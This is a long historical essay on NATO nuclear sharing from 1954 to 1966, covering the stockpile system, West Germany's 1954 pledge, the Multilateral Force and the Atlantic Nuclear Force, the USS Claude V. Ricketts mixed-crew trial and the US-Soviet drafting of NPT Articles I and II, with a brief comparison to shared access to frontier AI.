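# The end of NATO's Multilateral Force, the nuclear-sharing terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and shared access to frontier AI

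## Nuclear weapons in NATO and the fear of a West German bomb

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which countries without nuclear weapons host, train with, plan for or help deliver an ally's nuclear weapons. It developed in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949. American nuclear weapons have been in Europe since 1954. For about the next fifteen years, governments argued about how large a share the European allies should have in them and what a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should forbid. West Germany was central to both arguments. It joined NATO in 1955, would have been the main battlefield in a war with the Soviet Union, and had a growing economy that might one day allow it to build its own bomb.

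### Why NATO relied on American weapons

NATO governments did not expect to stop a Soviet invasion with troops and tanks alone. According to Alberque (2017), *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, American officials judged in 1951 that the Soviet Union and its allies could overwhelm Western Europe with conventional (non-nuclear) forces. The United States committed nuclear weapons to the defence of Europe in July 1953, and the first arrived in September 1954. NATO's planners then rewrote their war plans around early and rapid nuclear use. By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe.

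The public name for the strategy was massive retaliation. The United States threatened an early nuclear response to a Soviet attack and deliberately left its timing and scale open. In theory, even a small attack on West Berlin could have triggered that response. In *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, the historian Wolfgang Krieger (1995) points out that many of the short-range weapons would have exploded on German soil, and that the government in Bonn had practically no advance knowledge of when, where or on what scale NATO would use them.

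In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with some changes, carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. This gave the Europeans a second and opposite worry, that the Americans might not use their weapons at all. Krieger argues roughly that if any nuclear war is likely to do incalculable damage to the United States, American leaders will hesitate to start one unless a Soviet attack is plainly leading to a world war anyway. Allies and the Soviet leadership can both see this, so the American threat deters less than it did. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, some people at the time wondered whether the United States would really sacrifice New York for Paris or Hamburg.

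Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, met the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in a Paris hotel on 14 December 1957. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Chancellor Adenauer* (1957), Adenauer feared that American sentiment might change once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, and that the country might even use its right to leave NATO. Dulles saw no cause for concern. He said American planners already assumed that enough Soviet bombers would get through to inflict massive destruction, so it hardly mattered whether bombers or missiles did the damage. His answer about damage was reasonable, but he could offer only his own confidence in response to Adenauer's questions about American opinion and what a later government might do.

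### The stockpile system of December 1957

Two days later the NATO heads of government met in Paris. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957) announced that the alliance would set up stocks of nuclear warheads, "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need", and put intermediate-range ballistic missiles at the disposal of its supreme commander in Europe. Each deployment needed the agreement of the states directly concerned. In the record of the National Security Council (1957), which advises the US president on foreign and military policy, Dulles credits the French with first proposing a NATO stockpile that May.

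Under this system, an ally could own the aircraft, artillery or missiles and train its own crews to use them, but the warheads stayed in American custody. American forces guarded them and kept them apart from the allied launchers. In a war, the president of the United States would have to release the warheads to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American officer. Alberque explains that crews could fit and arm the warheads only after that release, and that the weapons then came under NATO's control.

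This became known as a two-key arrangement, because the ally and the United States both had to act before anyone could fire the weapon. Under an agreement between Washington and London in February 1958, for example, Britain took ownership of American-made missiles and manned them, the United States supplied the warheads, and launching was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The ally's key was only a veto. A British refusal would have kept those missiles on the ground, but it would not have stopped an American bomber from taking off somewhere else, and no ally could use its key to start a nuclear strike that the president did not want.

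American law set the outer limit. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954, reserved nuclear weapons to the United States government. Its central rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, makes it unlawful for anyone to transfer or acquire an atomic weapon except as a neighbouring section provides. Congress widened that neighbouring section in July 1958, and its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, shows how far lawmakers were ready to go:

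- The president may let an ally have the non-nuclear parts of a weapons system, to improve its training and readiness, provided that this does not contribute significantly to the ally's ability to design or build a weapon.
- Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for use in them, may go only to a country that has already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain met that condition in 1958 and West Germany did not.
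- In every case the ally must be contributing substantially to the common defence, and the president must find that the transfer poses no unreasonable risk.

The list does not include complete warheads. A president who wanted to give one to an ally outright would first have had to go back to Congress, and this complicated every later plan for nuclear sharing.

*Missile Bases In Europe Planned*, a newspaper report of November 1957, describes Dulles as doubting that the custody rule needed changing and promising that the United States would not force missiles on any country that did not want them. France had floated the idea of a stockpile, but it then refused to have American nuclear weapons on its territory for any forces unless it had primary control of them, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the nuclear-sharing debates of 1960. West Germany accepted the arrangement.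 Krieger notes that Adenauer's government, despite strong public resistance to nuclear weapons early in 1957, won a massive election victory that September and in April 1958 sent its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, to Washington to order the first launchers.

### What West Germany renounced in 1954

West Germany could take part in the stockpile without breaking the promise it had made three years earlier, because that promise was narrower than many later accounts suggest. In 1954 the Western powers agreed to end their occupation, let West Germany rearm and bring it into NATO. In return, Adenauer made a declaration about armaments at a conference in London on 3 October. Seven West European states wrote it into the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), which they signed in Paris on 23 October. The Protocol took effect on 6 May 1955, according to the British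 Foreign Office's official print, *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955).

West Germany undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The undertaking was strict within those terms. Its definition of an atomic weapon included parts and materials specially designed for one but did not cover civilian research, and West Germany accepted outside inspection. Adenauer also promised not to build certain missiles, warships and strategic bombers, but the other signatories could relax those limits by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander requested it. The protocol contained no such procedure for atomic weapons.

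The pledge left open nearly everything except manufacture at home. West Germany had not promised to refuse weapons from abroad or to stay out of a project that built them in another country. Members of the British parliament noticed this within weeks. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, assured them that any proposal to equip German forces with atomic weapons would need the unanimous approval of NATO's council (Hansard, 1954). Sydney Silverman, a Labour member, then asked him to confirm that, manufacture aside, West Germany was no more forbidden to hold and use such weapons than any other member. Eden did not contradict him, but answered that there would be complete information about everyone's armaments. The barrier to a West German arsenal of imported bombs was therefore the veto of its allies, which depended on their willingness to use it, rather than any pledge from Bonn.

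### Who feared German access, and why

In 1957 France secretly offered to develop and produce nuclear warheads with West Germany. Krieger judges that this would have been legal, because the 1954 undertaking covered only weapons built on German soil. When Adenauer met Dulles that December, he mentioned a plan for France, West Germany and Italy to research nuclear weapons together.

The French attitude is the hardest to pin down. French leaders had good reason to want German money and industry behind a European nuclear force, so long as France led it. They had much less reason to want a nuclear-armed Germany as an equal, and Charles de Gaulle dropped the joint project soon after he returned to power in 1958. The French seem to have feared German access to nuclear weapons unless France set the terms.

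The Soviet leadership objected because of the war and West Germany's rearmament since. Washington was by then proposing the Multilateral Force, a jointly crewed NATO fleet with nuclear weapons. Georgi Kornienko, a Soviet diplomat, told American officials that handling those weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", according to documents described by the Wilson Center. Soviet leaders had earlier backed the Rapacki Plan of 1957 and 1958, named after Poland's foreign minister, for a central Europe free of nuclear weapons. Krieger warns against reading too much into that support, because a nuclear-free zone would in time have required Soviet nuclear forces to leave East Germany as well, and those forces helped to justify the large Soviet army that kept the region under control.

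Polish leaders were, if anything, more worried than their Soviet ally. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of declassified documents, reprints a candid account of the disagreement that Władysław Gomułka, who led Poland's ruling party, gave his Central Committee in November 1964. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader until the month before, had privately been fairly relaxed about a joint NATO force. He thought that it would not alter the military balance, that it would tie West Germany to the United States, which could restrain it, and that the alternative, West Germany turning to France for atomic weapons, might be worse. American officials were making a similar argument in favour of the force. Gomułka said that the Polish leadership was "decidedly of another point of view". The Poles thought Khrushchev's reasoning led straight to accepting the force in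 silence.

The British government feared Germany and was also concerned about Britain's status. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told President John F. Kennedy in December 1962 that Germany was "dangerous, but not as much as before the war". Krieger gives more weight to the concern about status. Britain had a special nuclear relationship with Washington and did not want France to get one too, and a nuclear partnership between Paris and Bonn would have shifted the balance in Western Europe towards France.

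Dwight D. Eisenhower, president until January 1961, had no objection to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time". Kennedy opposed a German bomb, and he opposed helping the French nuclear programme partly because it would make the Germans more likely to want weapons of their own. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe if Germany began a weapons programme. American intelligence found no such programme, though that does not settle whether Bonn ever wanted one. American policymakers worried that a later West German government might think differently from Adenauer's, and they based policy on that worry.

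### The idea of a treaty

West Germany was the most sensitive case but not the only one. *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959* (1994) describes several European countries as appearing close to becoming nuclear powers in the late 1950s and 1960s. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. Ireland had been pressing at the United Nations for a general agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and on 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted the Irish proposal as Resolution 1665. It called for a treaty under which states with nuclear weapons would not give up control of them to others, and states without them would not make them or otherwise acquire control of them.

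Kennedy gave the idea urgency in March 1963, when he warned that by the 1970s a president might face as many as 25 states with nuclear weapons. That was at the pessimistic end of his government's estimates. Alberque reports that a month earlier the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told Kennedy to expect eight new nuclear states within ten years, on top of the existing four. Even McNamara's figure would have tripled the number. The administration responded by joining the Irish-led effort for a treaty, while also trying to give its allies enough reassurance, and enough of a part in NATO's nuclear forces, that they would not want their own nuclear weapons. These two policies became harder to reconcile as the administration offered its allies more.

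The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and commits its members to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty defines the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states and all other members as non-nuclear-weapon states.

People compare access to frontier AI with nuclear sharing because an ally of the leading country faces a similar choice between relying on a capability that someone else can withhold and paying to develop its own. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Hosted access is the use of a model that runs on its owner's systems, which the owner can withdraw. A national AI programme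 is a state-backed effort to build frontier models at home or with chosen partners.

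## The Multilateral Force and its British rival, 1960–1965

The largest of these American offers was a share in the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed fleet of ships carrying American-made nuclear missiles. The participating NATO governments would have owned the ships and missiles jointly, and sailors from several countries would have served together on board. The allies negotiated over the fleet for five years but never built it. Much of the argument was about who would own and crew it and who could veto its use.

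### From five submarines to a surface fleet

Early in 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, asked the Harvard professor Robert Bowie for a report on NATO's next ten years. Bowie proposed a jointly run missile force. In a recollection held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he said that Eisenhower was interested at once. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from that year, Eisenhower thought such a force would help pull NATO together but asked how vulnerable surface ships would be. His defence secretary, Thomas Gates, replied that aircraft and submarines could attack the ships but that missiles could not hit a moving ship. Gates also said that putting the European missiles on coastal vessels would cost about $225 million, compared with about $750 million for submarines.

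Herter took the idea to NATO's ministers in Paris on 16 December 1960. His offer had three parts, according to *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1961), a summary of the meeting. The United States would place five submarines with 80 of its new Polaris ballistic missiles under NATO's supreme commander by the end of 1963. The allies would buy about 100 more medium-range missiles from the United States, and NATO would discuss a joint system of political control.

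The ministers welcomed the submarines but were more cautious about the rest of the proposal. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting*, the Canadian minister, Howard Green, asked for a communiqué that played down the discussion. Eisenhower had five weeks left in office, and Herter agreed that he had presented only a concept and added that he could not commit Congress. The communiqué from NATO (1960) therefore records that the United States "suggested the concept" and that the allies would study it.

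Kennedy committed himself to the plan in a speech in Ottawa in May 1961, though he saw no urgent military need for it (Kustnetsov, *The Multilateral Force debates*, 2004). In 1962 his government told its NATO ambassador to avoid appearing to submit an American plan. It also told him that Washington would consider only a sea-based force that the allies owned, manned and controlled together (State Department, *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*).

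The plan became urgent in December 1962, after Kennedy cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was counting on. He met Macmillan at Nassau and offered him Polaris missiles instead, for British submarines that would form part of a NATO force. The Nassau agreement mixed two designs. A multinational force would consist of national units with national crews under NATO command. Officials called these "paragraph 6 forces", after the relevant part of the agreement. A multilateral force would have mixed crews and joint ownership. Kennedy made France a similar offer, and de Gaulle rejected it on 14 January 1963 at the press conference where he also refused Britain entry to the Common Market. Ten days later, Kennedy's *Statement by the President on the Proposed Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force* (1963) announced that a senior diplomat, Livingston Merchant, would lead the negotiations.

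Merchant left for Europe in February with a proposal for surface ships instead of submarines. He told Kennedy that the ships would be available sooner and their crews would need less training. European yards could also build them, whereas only American yards could build the submarines. Lahti (2009) adds in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the American military wanted to keep its submarine reactors secret. The switch was less abrupt than Time magazine portrayed it that spring. Gates had compared the prices in 1960, and Foy Kohler, a State Department official, had told NATO's supreme commander that the original suggestion was mainly for small ships.

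### Ownership, cost and the veto

The 1963 plan was for 25 ships that looked like merchant vessels, with eight Polaris missiles each, or 200 in total, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. The force would come under NATO's supreme commander, like NATO's existing forces. Either NATO or a consortium of the paying members would own the ships and missiles, according to a March 1963 newspaper report, The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*.

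Merchant's working estimate, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from February 1963, was $1.8 billion for eight submarines and slightly more for 25 surface ships. The surface fleet's advantage was therefore a lower cost per missile. If each submarine had carried 16 missiles, as Herter's would have, the eight would have held 128, and the surface fleet would have carried over 50 per cent more. *Time* put the cost at $500 million a year and reported that West Germany had agreed to pay 40 per cent, or $200 million. According to Kustnetsov, Britain showed some willingness to pay 10 per cent. Greece and Turkey would join only with American financial help, and Norway and Denmark stayed out of the talks.

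A committee of the participating governments would have had to agree unanimously to fire. West Germany, Italy or Belgium could therefore have stopped the fleet from firing, but all the European members together could not have fired its weapons without Washington's agreement. Under the two-key arrangement, an ally could already veto the use of its own launchers. The MLF would have extended that veto to a whole fleet and made the ally a co-owner of the weapons. Kennedy immediately doubted that the force could have any real attraction unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up.

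Joint ownership also conflicted with American law. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting that same month, Kennedy learned only then that the fleet would need changes to the rules on warhead custody. His officials wanted the United States to exercise control through its vote on the committee, as the other members would, rather than have American guards watch each warhead on a jointly owned ship. Kennedy would have preferred a plan that left the law unchanged, but he appeared to give way when his advisers argued that the offer would lose most of its political effect without the change. Lahti describes the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy as unenthusiastic.

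West Germany was the ally most willing to accept these terms. Adenauer wrote to Kennedy at the end of April 1963, accepting both the surface ships and the need for American consent to fire. But Bonn did not want smaller European partners to have a veto over the fleet, and according to Lahti it opposed a unanimity rule except during a start-up period.

### Why Washington wanted the fleet, and why critics did not

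The military case for the MLF was weak. Kustnetsov points out that even with the MLF in service, the United States would have held 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons, and Lahti finds that by 1963 American officials saw little need for new medium-range missiles in Europe. The aims were mainly political. In a separate State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kohler said the mixed-crew idea had developed "partly to deal with the German problem".

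Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, argued that the alternative to the fleet was more national nuclear forces and closer collaboration between France and West Germany. Merchant thought the Germans would pay a lot of money for "first-class citizenship" in the alliance. Supporters of European unity, led by Jean Monnet, liked the fleet as a joint European and Atlantic undertaking, and some people hoped it might one day become a European force.

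It is less clear how many of these people expected the fleet to be built. Lahti concludes from the records that Kennedy and several senior officials offered it as a tactical move to keep West Germany from aligning with France, and hoped the allies would turn it down. David Bruce, the ambassador in London, wanted to give the allies "a means, even a façade, of answering de Gaulle's argument" for European control. The February 1963 memorandum partly supports this reading, because in it Kennedy repeatedly raises the danger of tying the United States to a project that might fail. But Rusk and Merchant urged him to make a serious attempt, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted the fleet for its own sake. Lahti's interpretation fits the president better than it fits the diplomats who negotiated with the allies. Allied governments dealt mostly with these diplomats, so they had reason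 to think Washington was keener on the fleet than it was.

Lahti cites several observers who thought that Bonn had never asked for a bigger part in long-range nuclear forces and backed the Multilateral Force largely to please the Americans, who had proposed it largely to please Bonn. In her view, Adenauer's government then came to want it for its own reasons, above all to tie the United States to Europe. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, gave McNamara that reason in 1964. He also said that his government was afraid of its own people, some of whom would push for more if Germany had no part in the fleet.

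The British and French argued that the fleet would encourage the ambitions it was supposed to contain, and Kennedy shared the worry. Franz Josef Strauss, by then out of office, called a surface force "ridiculous, too vulnerable" and complained that its missiles were too inaccurate and its warheads too powerful. Some allied politicians feared that paying for the fleet would leave less for conventional forces. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, was personally in favour but faced strong opposition from his country's Senate and defence ministry. Fritz Erler, a leading West German Social Democrat, thought the expense unnecessary and wanted Europeans to have a larger role in strategic planning instead. NATO eventually turned to this approach, known as the software solution, which gave allies a share in planning without a share in the weapons.

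### The trial aboard the USS Claude V. Ricketts

One practical objection, that sailors from seven navies might not be able to run a modern warship together, was easy to test. In July 1963 Kennedy asked for a study of an experimental ship with a mixed crew, according to *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (1963). Ball supported the idea but thought it would look better if the Germans or Italians proposed it.

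The navy chose a guided-missile destroyer, the USS Biddle, and renamed it the USS Claude V. Ricketts in 1964. The trial ran for 18 months from the middle of that year. A caption in Wikimedia Commons' *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965* breaks down the crew by country:

| Country | Crew members | Officers among them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 174 | 10 |
| West Germany | 42 | 2 |
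| Italy | 32 | 2 |
| Greece | 26 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 1 |
| Turkey | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 329 | 20 |

Everyone worked in English. The navy assigned bunks by department, not nationality, and a typical watch on the bridge had an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy, a German at the wheel and a British boatswain's mate. The captain handled discipline together with the senior officer from the offender's country. Each navy set its own sailors' pay, in dollars. American ships served no alcohol, and Stars and Stripes (1964), the American forces' newspaper, reported that the men received a small daily supplement to make up for the drinks allowance they would have had at home.

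The policy was that no country should provide more than 40 per cent of any department. Americans made up about 53 per cent (on the figures above) of the crew, so they must have exceeded that limit in at least one department.

The ship spent five months in the Mediterranean in 1965. When it returned, its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, said he was more convinced than before that mixed crews were "militarily feasible", according to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. When the trial ended, Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, said the navy had "singularly achieved" its aim of showing that men of different nations could handle a complex ship smoothly and effectively. *'In Common Cause'* (Priest, 2005) also judges the trial a considerable success, but sees inherent disadvantages in using mixed crews over the long term.

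The trial settled the doubts about seamanship, but not the governments' disagreement about ownership and the veto. The Ricketts was an American destroyer with an American captain and second-in-command, and it carried no Polaris missiles, so it could not test either issue.

### Opposition from France and the Soviet bloc

When France and West Germany signed a treaty of friendship in January 1963, the French government told Bonn that it would understand if West Germany pursued the fleet. Its attitude changed in late October 1964, when an agreement on the fleet looked close. Prime Minister Georges Pompidou made clear that joining would end cooperation under the treaty. According to Kustnetsov, the French also threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market.

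The timing was awkward for Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer as chancellor in October 1963. He supported the fleet more firmly than Adenauer had and was less drawn to de Gaulle. But France was also pressing him for a Common Market agreement on grain prices that would hurt German farmers, and he had promised a decision by 15 December. He tried to keep the two questions separate, but most observers soon saw them as a single crisis.

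Moscow's position shifted more than its public statements suggested. On 2 October 1963 Khrushchev told his allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, that the Soviet Union would not oppose NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements as long as a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. Gomułka replied angrily within a week, Alberque recounts, and wanted any treaty to ban multilateral nuclear forces by name. But he had no objection to nuclear weapons spreading to China and other communist states, which Khrushchev did not want. The East German leaders asked the Soviet Union at least to keep opposing the fleet in public, for propaganda.

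Alberque thinks these complaints had some effect. A few weeks later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned Kennedy and Rusk of "dire consequences" if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons in practice, and said Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the fleet. This was a harder line than Khrushchev's October message. The timing fits Alberque's explanation, but Gromyko may have been asking for more than his government would have settled for.

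Behind the propaganda, Soviet officials feared a change in the fleet's voting rules. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority decisions, which would remove the American veto. He had some grounds for this, since Bonn did dislike the unanimity rule, but American officials understood that the Germans objected to the other Europeans' vetoes, not the American one. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, his successors took the harder position. Gromyko told Rusk that December that the Soviet Union would regard the fleet, in whatever form, as a hostile act.

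### The Atlantic Nuclear Force

Britain had never liked the fleet. Its officials thought it an expensive answer to a German threat that did not exist, and the country was short of both money and sailors. But if Britain stayed out, it risked losing influence in the alliance. Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in October 1964 under pressure to give up the independent British deterrent, made a counter-proposal. Alberque lists five components of its Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF):

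- most of Britain's V-bombers, its long-range nuclear aircraft
- Britain's Polaris submarines
- at least as many American Polaris submarines
- a jointly owned surface element with mixed crews, in which the non-nuclear allies could take part
- any forces that France chose to contribute

The MLF survived only as the fourth item in Britain's proposal for an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF). Most of the ANF would have been British and American forces with national crews. Britain could have put its existing deterrent into NATO and let the allies help pay for it.

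Wilson brought the plan to Washington in December. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) for 7 December records the ministers arguing about it while he and President Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, were out of the room. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, offered four submarines and five or six squadrons of V-bombers, about a third of the force's power. He and the foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, argued that Germany would be equal if it shared control of the weapons Britain contributed, whoever crewed them. Ball replied that the Germans would not see it that way. If Britain alone stayed out of the mixed crews, West Germany would again have a lower status than Britain, and Erhard's government had staked its prestige on the mixed fleet.

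They also disagreed about the veto. The British wanted the United States to state clearly that it would keep its veto. Britain would have its own, but Gordon Walker said there was a point beyond which one nation could not hold out against the others. Ball would not promise that the American veto would last for ever whatever happened in Europe, because that would help de Gaulle's supporters. He also thought they were arguing about words. This was a reasonable view, since McNamara had already told von Hassel categorically that the United States would keep its veto, and von Hassel had accepted this.

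The dispute over crews was harder to settle. The ANF suited London because most of the British contribution could stay in British hands, but for the same reason it was second-best for Bonn. A larger mixed fleet with British sailors on board would have satisfied the Germans but brought back the costs and the German role that the British wanted to avoid. According to Alberque, Johnson concluded that whatever was acceptable to one would be intolerable to the other. Strauss later joked that the ANF had sunk the MLF, though neither fleet ever came into being.

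### Johnson's retreat

Johnson at first gave the force qualified support. In April 1964 he told the State Department to reach agreement with the Europeans by the end of the year, but without "trying to shove the project down the throats" of anyone. A working group of eight NATO countries had been meeting in Paris since October 1963 to draft a charter, but it stalled on many legal, political and technical questions. In the autumn of 1964 Erhard added to the trouble by suggesting that Bonn and Washington might go ahead on their own. By December, Johnson faced French threats, British reluctance and doubtful support from the other allies. A few days before he met Wilson, he dropped the deadline and decided to stop pressing the Europeans.

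President Johnson set out the new policy in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), dated 17 December. No American official was to press for a binding agreement without his specific instructions. Any charter would have to require American consent before the force could fire its nuclear weapons. He saw no American need for even an agreement in principle within the next three months.

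Johnson did not abandon the idea. He listed the advantages of a joint force, among them that it would "greatly reduce the danger of any separate nuclear adventure by the Germans", and promised not to delay if other governments wanted to move quickly. But the United States would not sign an agreement with Britain that ignored Germany's legitimate interests, or one with Germany that ignored those of other Europeans, and it would sign no agreement until it had carefully explored French opinion. These conditions made quick progress unlikely, because Britain and Germany could not agree and France opposed the whole project.

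Alberque reports that Johnson leaked this classified memorandum to the *International Herald Tribune* so that the Soviet leadership and the fleet's supporters in the State Department would understand his position. The article he cites is dated 13 December, four days before the memorandum. Either that date is wrong or the newspaper had an earlier version of the guidance. Alberque also describes the ANF as Britain's response to Johnson's public retreat and dates it to January 1965, but the ministers were already arguing over it in the White House on 7 December. The British plan was therefore one of the pressures on Johnson before he issued the memorandum.

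The project lost momentum in 1965, though nobody cancelled it. John Leddy, who took a senior post in the State Department around May, recalled in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969) that the MLF was "barely alive" by then and that nobody had really prepared Congress or the public for it. Belgium and Turkey left the Paris Working Group, which stopped work that month. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, an American official had advised keeping up "some quiet forward movement" there until after West Germany's election in September. The administration also thought continued talks would help Erhard resist de Gaulle and his German admirers. Ball and other supporters kept lobbying the allies, and Johnson learned of this only later.

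Many historians date the end of the plan to Johnson's decision of December 1964. *Killing the MLF* argues that important people in the American and German governments kept supporting it well into 1966, and that Wilson's government deserves some of the credit for ending it. The documents support the later date. In April 1966 Johnson was still asking for one set of proposals that assumed a "NATO Nuclear Force" and another that did not, according to the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*.

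By the end of 1965, though, most of the practical work had moved elsewhere. At the end of May, McNamara had proposed a committee of defence ministers to give the allies more say in nuclear planning, and it first met on 27 November. Four days later the Ricketts stopped sailing with a mixed crew.

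## The 1966 bargain between Washington and Moscow

By the end of 1965 almost nobody was working on the Multilateral Force (MLF), but the United States still insisted on its right to create one. The Soviet government would not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that allowed such a fleet. The two governments settled the matter in private talks between September and December 1966, and the wording they agreed on became Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

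The official forum was the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight nonaligned countries had seats, though France never took its seat. West Germany, the country that worried Moscow most, had only an observer there.

Washington could not easily drop the fleet, because Bonn had made its signature of a non-proliferation treaty conditional on it. Gerhard Schröder, the West German foreign minister, said in July 1965 that his country would promise its allies not to acquire nuclear weapons if a multilateral force or "something similar" came into being. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this gave the fleet too much importance. According to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a State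 Department history based on classified telegrams, he had warned in April 1965 that the United States might end up with neither a joint force nor a treaty, because it had spent the critical years defending the force.

Foster proposed telling Moscow privately that Washington would not press its allies to agree to a joint force, without renouncing the idea in public. The treaty could then use wording that neither banned nor approved a transfer of control to a group of states. A week later, the senior officials who oversaw arms control accepted the idea of neutral wording, but the State Department kept asking for text that would plainly protect the force. The eventual bargain followed Foster's outline quite closely.

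### The rival drafts of 1965 and 1966

The United States submitted its draft treaty in Geneva on 17 August 1965. Under it, nuclear powers would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "into the national control" of a country without them, either directly or through a military alliance. They would also promise not to increase the number of states or other bodies with independent power to use such weapons. Because the transfer ban covered only "national" control, the draft allowed a NATO fleet that could fire only with American consent, which would give no single country control and would create no new independent power.

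Britain publicly disagreed with part of this. Its disarmament minister, Lord Chalfont, objected that the American text would also allow a future European force to decide by majority vote, without a veto for the existing nuclear powers.

The Soviet Union replied with its own draft on 24 September. The draft barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons "directly, or indirectly, through third States or groups of States", and from giving other countries "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". It also barred them from giving allied troops the weapons, or control over their "emplacement or use", even if those troops served under an alliance's command. The draft did not name the MLF, but Soviet officials made clear that they meant to ban it.

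On 19 November 1965 both governments voted for UN General Assembly Resolution 2028, which asked the Geneva committee for a non-proliferation treaty without loopholes. The vote did little to settle their argument, since each side thought the other's draft contained the loophole. The resolution also committed them to an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, which India, Sweden and others took to mean progress on nuclear disarmament.

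The Americans amended their draft on 21 March 1966. They added a ban on giving control to an association of non-nuclear states, and defined control as being entitled or able to fire nuclear weapons without a "concurrent decision" by a nuclear power. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had insisted on this definition in January, after Foster had left for Europe. Foster disliked it because he thought "concurrent decision" implied that two governments would decide together, and he expected the Soviet negotiators to notice. The British preferred "consent", but Washington rejected that word because a nuclear power could consent in advance and leave the decision to somebody else.

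Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, explained to the Soviet delegation that the effect would be to require a nuclear power that formed a joint force to keep its veto or put its entire arsenal into the force. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, answered that non-nuclear states could still own the weapons and have them at their disposal, and would be barred only from firing them.

| | Two-key weapons | Multilateral Force | NATO planning committee |
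|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, August 1965 | Allowed | Allowed, if it added no new independent power to use nuclear weapons | Allowed |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Banned, on a plain reading | Banned | Apparently banned, in the American reading |
| US amendment, March 1966 | Allowed | Allowed, if a nuclear power kept its veto or put in its whole arsenal | Allowed |

The Soviet row of the table is less certain than it looks, because Soviet officials contradicted one another about what they wanted. In a December 1965 speech, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko attacked the two-key system and any attempt to use a NATO committee as cover for West German access to nuclear weapons. Premier Alexei Kosygin told Chalfont that even consultation and planning would rule out a treaty if they brought West Germany closer to the weapons. But in March 1966 Oleg Grinevsky, a member of the Soviet delegation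 in Geneva, told the Americans that his government would make speeches against the existing arrangements and would not insist on banning them in the end.

### The problem with "physical access"

In June another Soviet delegate, Yuli Vorontsov, similarly told the Americans that Moscow's real concern was West German "physical access" to nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, took up the phrase and circulated a short draft that would have banned nuclear powers from granting physical access to anyone else.

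His own officials soon found that NATO already granted it. Under the two-key arrangements, allied soldiers transported American warheads and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles, while the United States kept legal custody and fitted the weapons with electronic locks. On 28 June, however, Foster had told the Geneva committee that the allies did none of these things. In *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the diplomat U. Alexis Johnson (1966) told Rusk that an officer on the Joint Staff had approved the statement on the theory that a warhead was not a nuclear weapon until someone had keyed it to fire. Before that it was only "a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Johnson did not think anyone could defend this definition politically.

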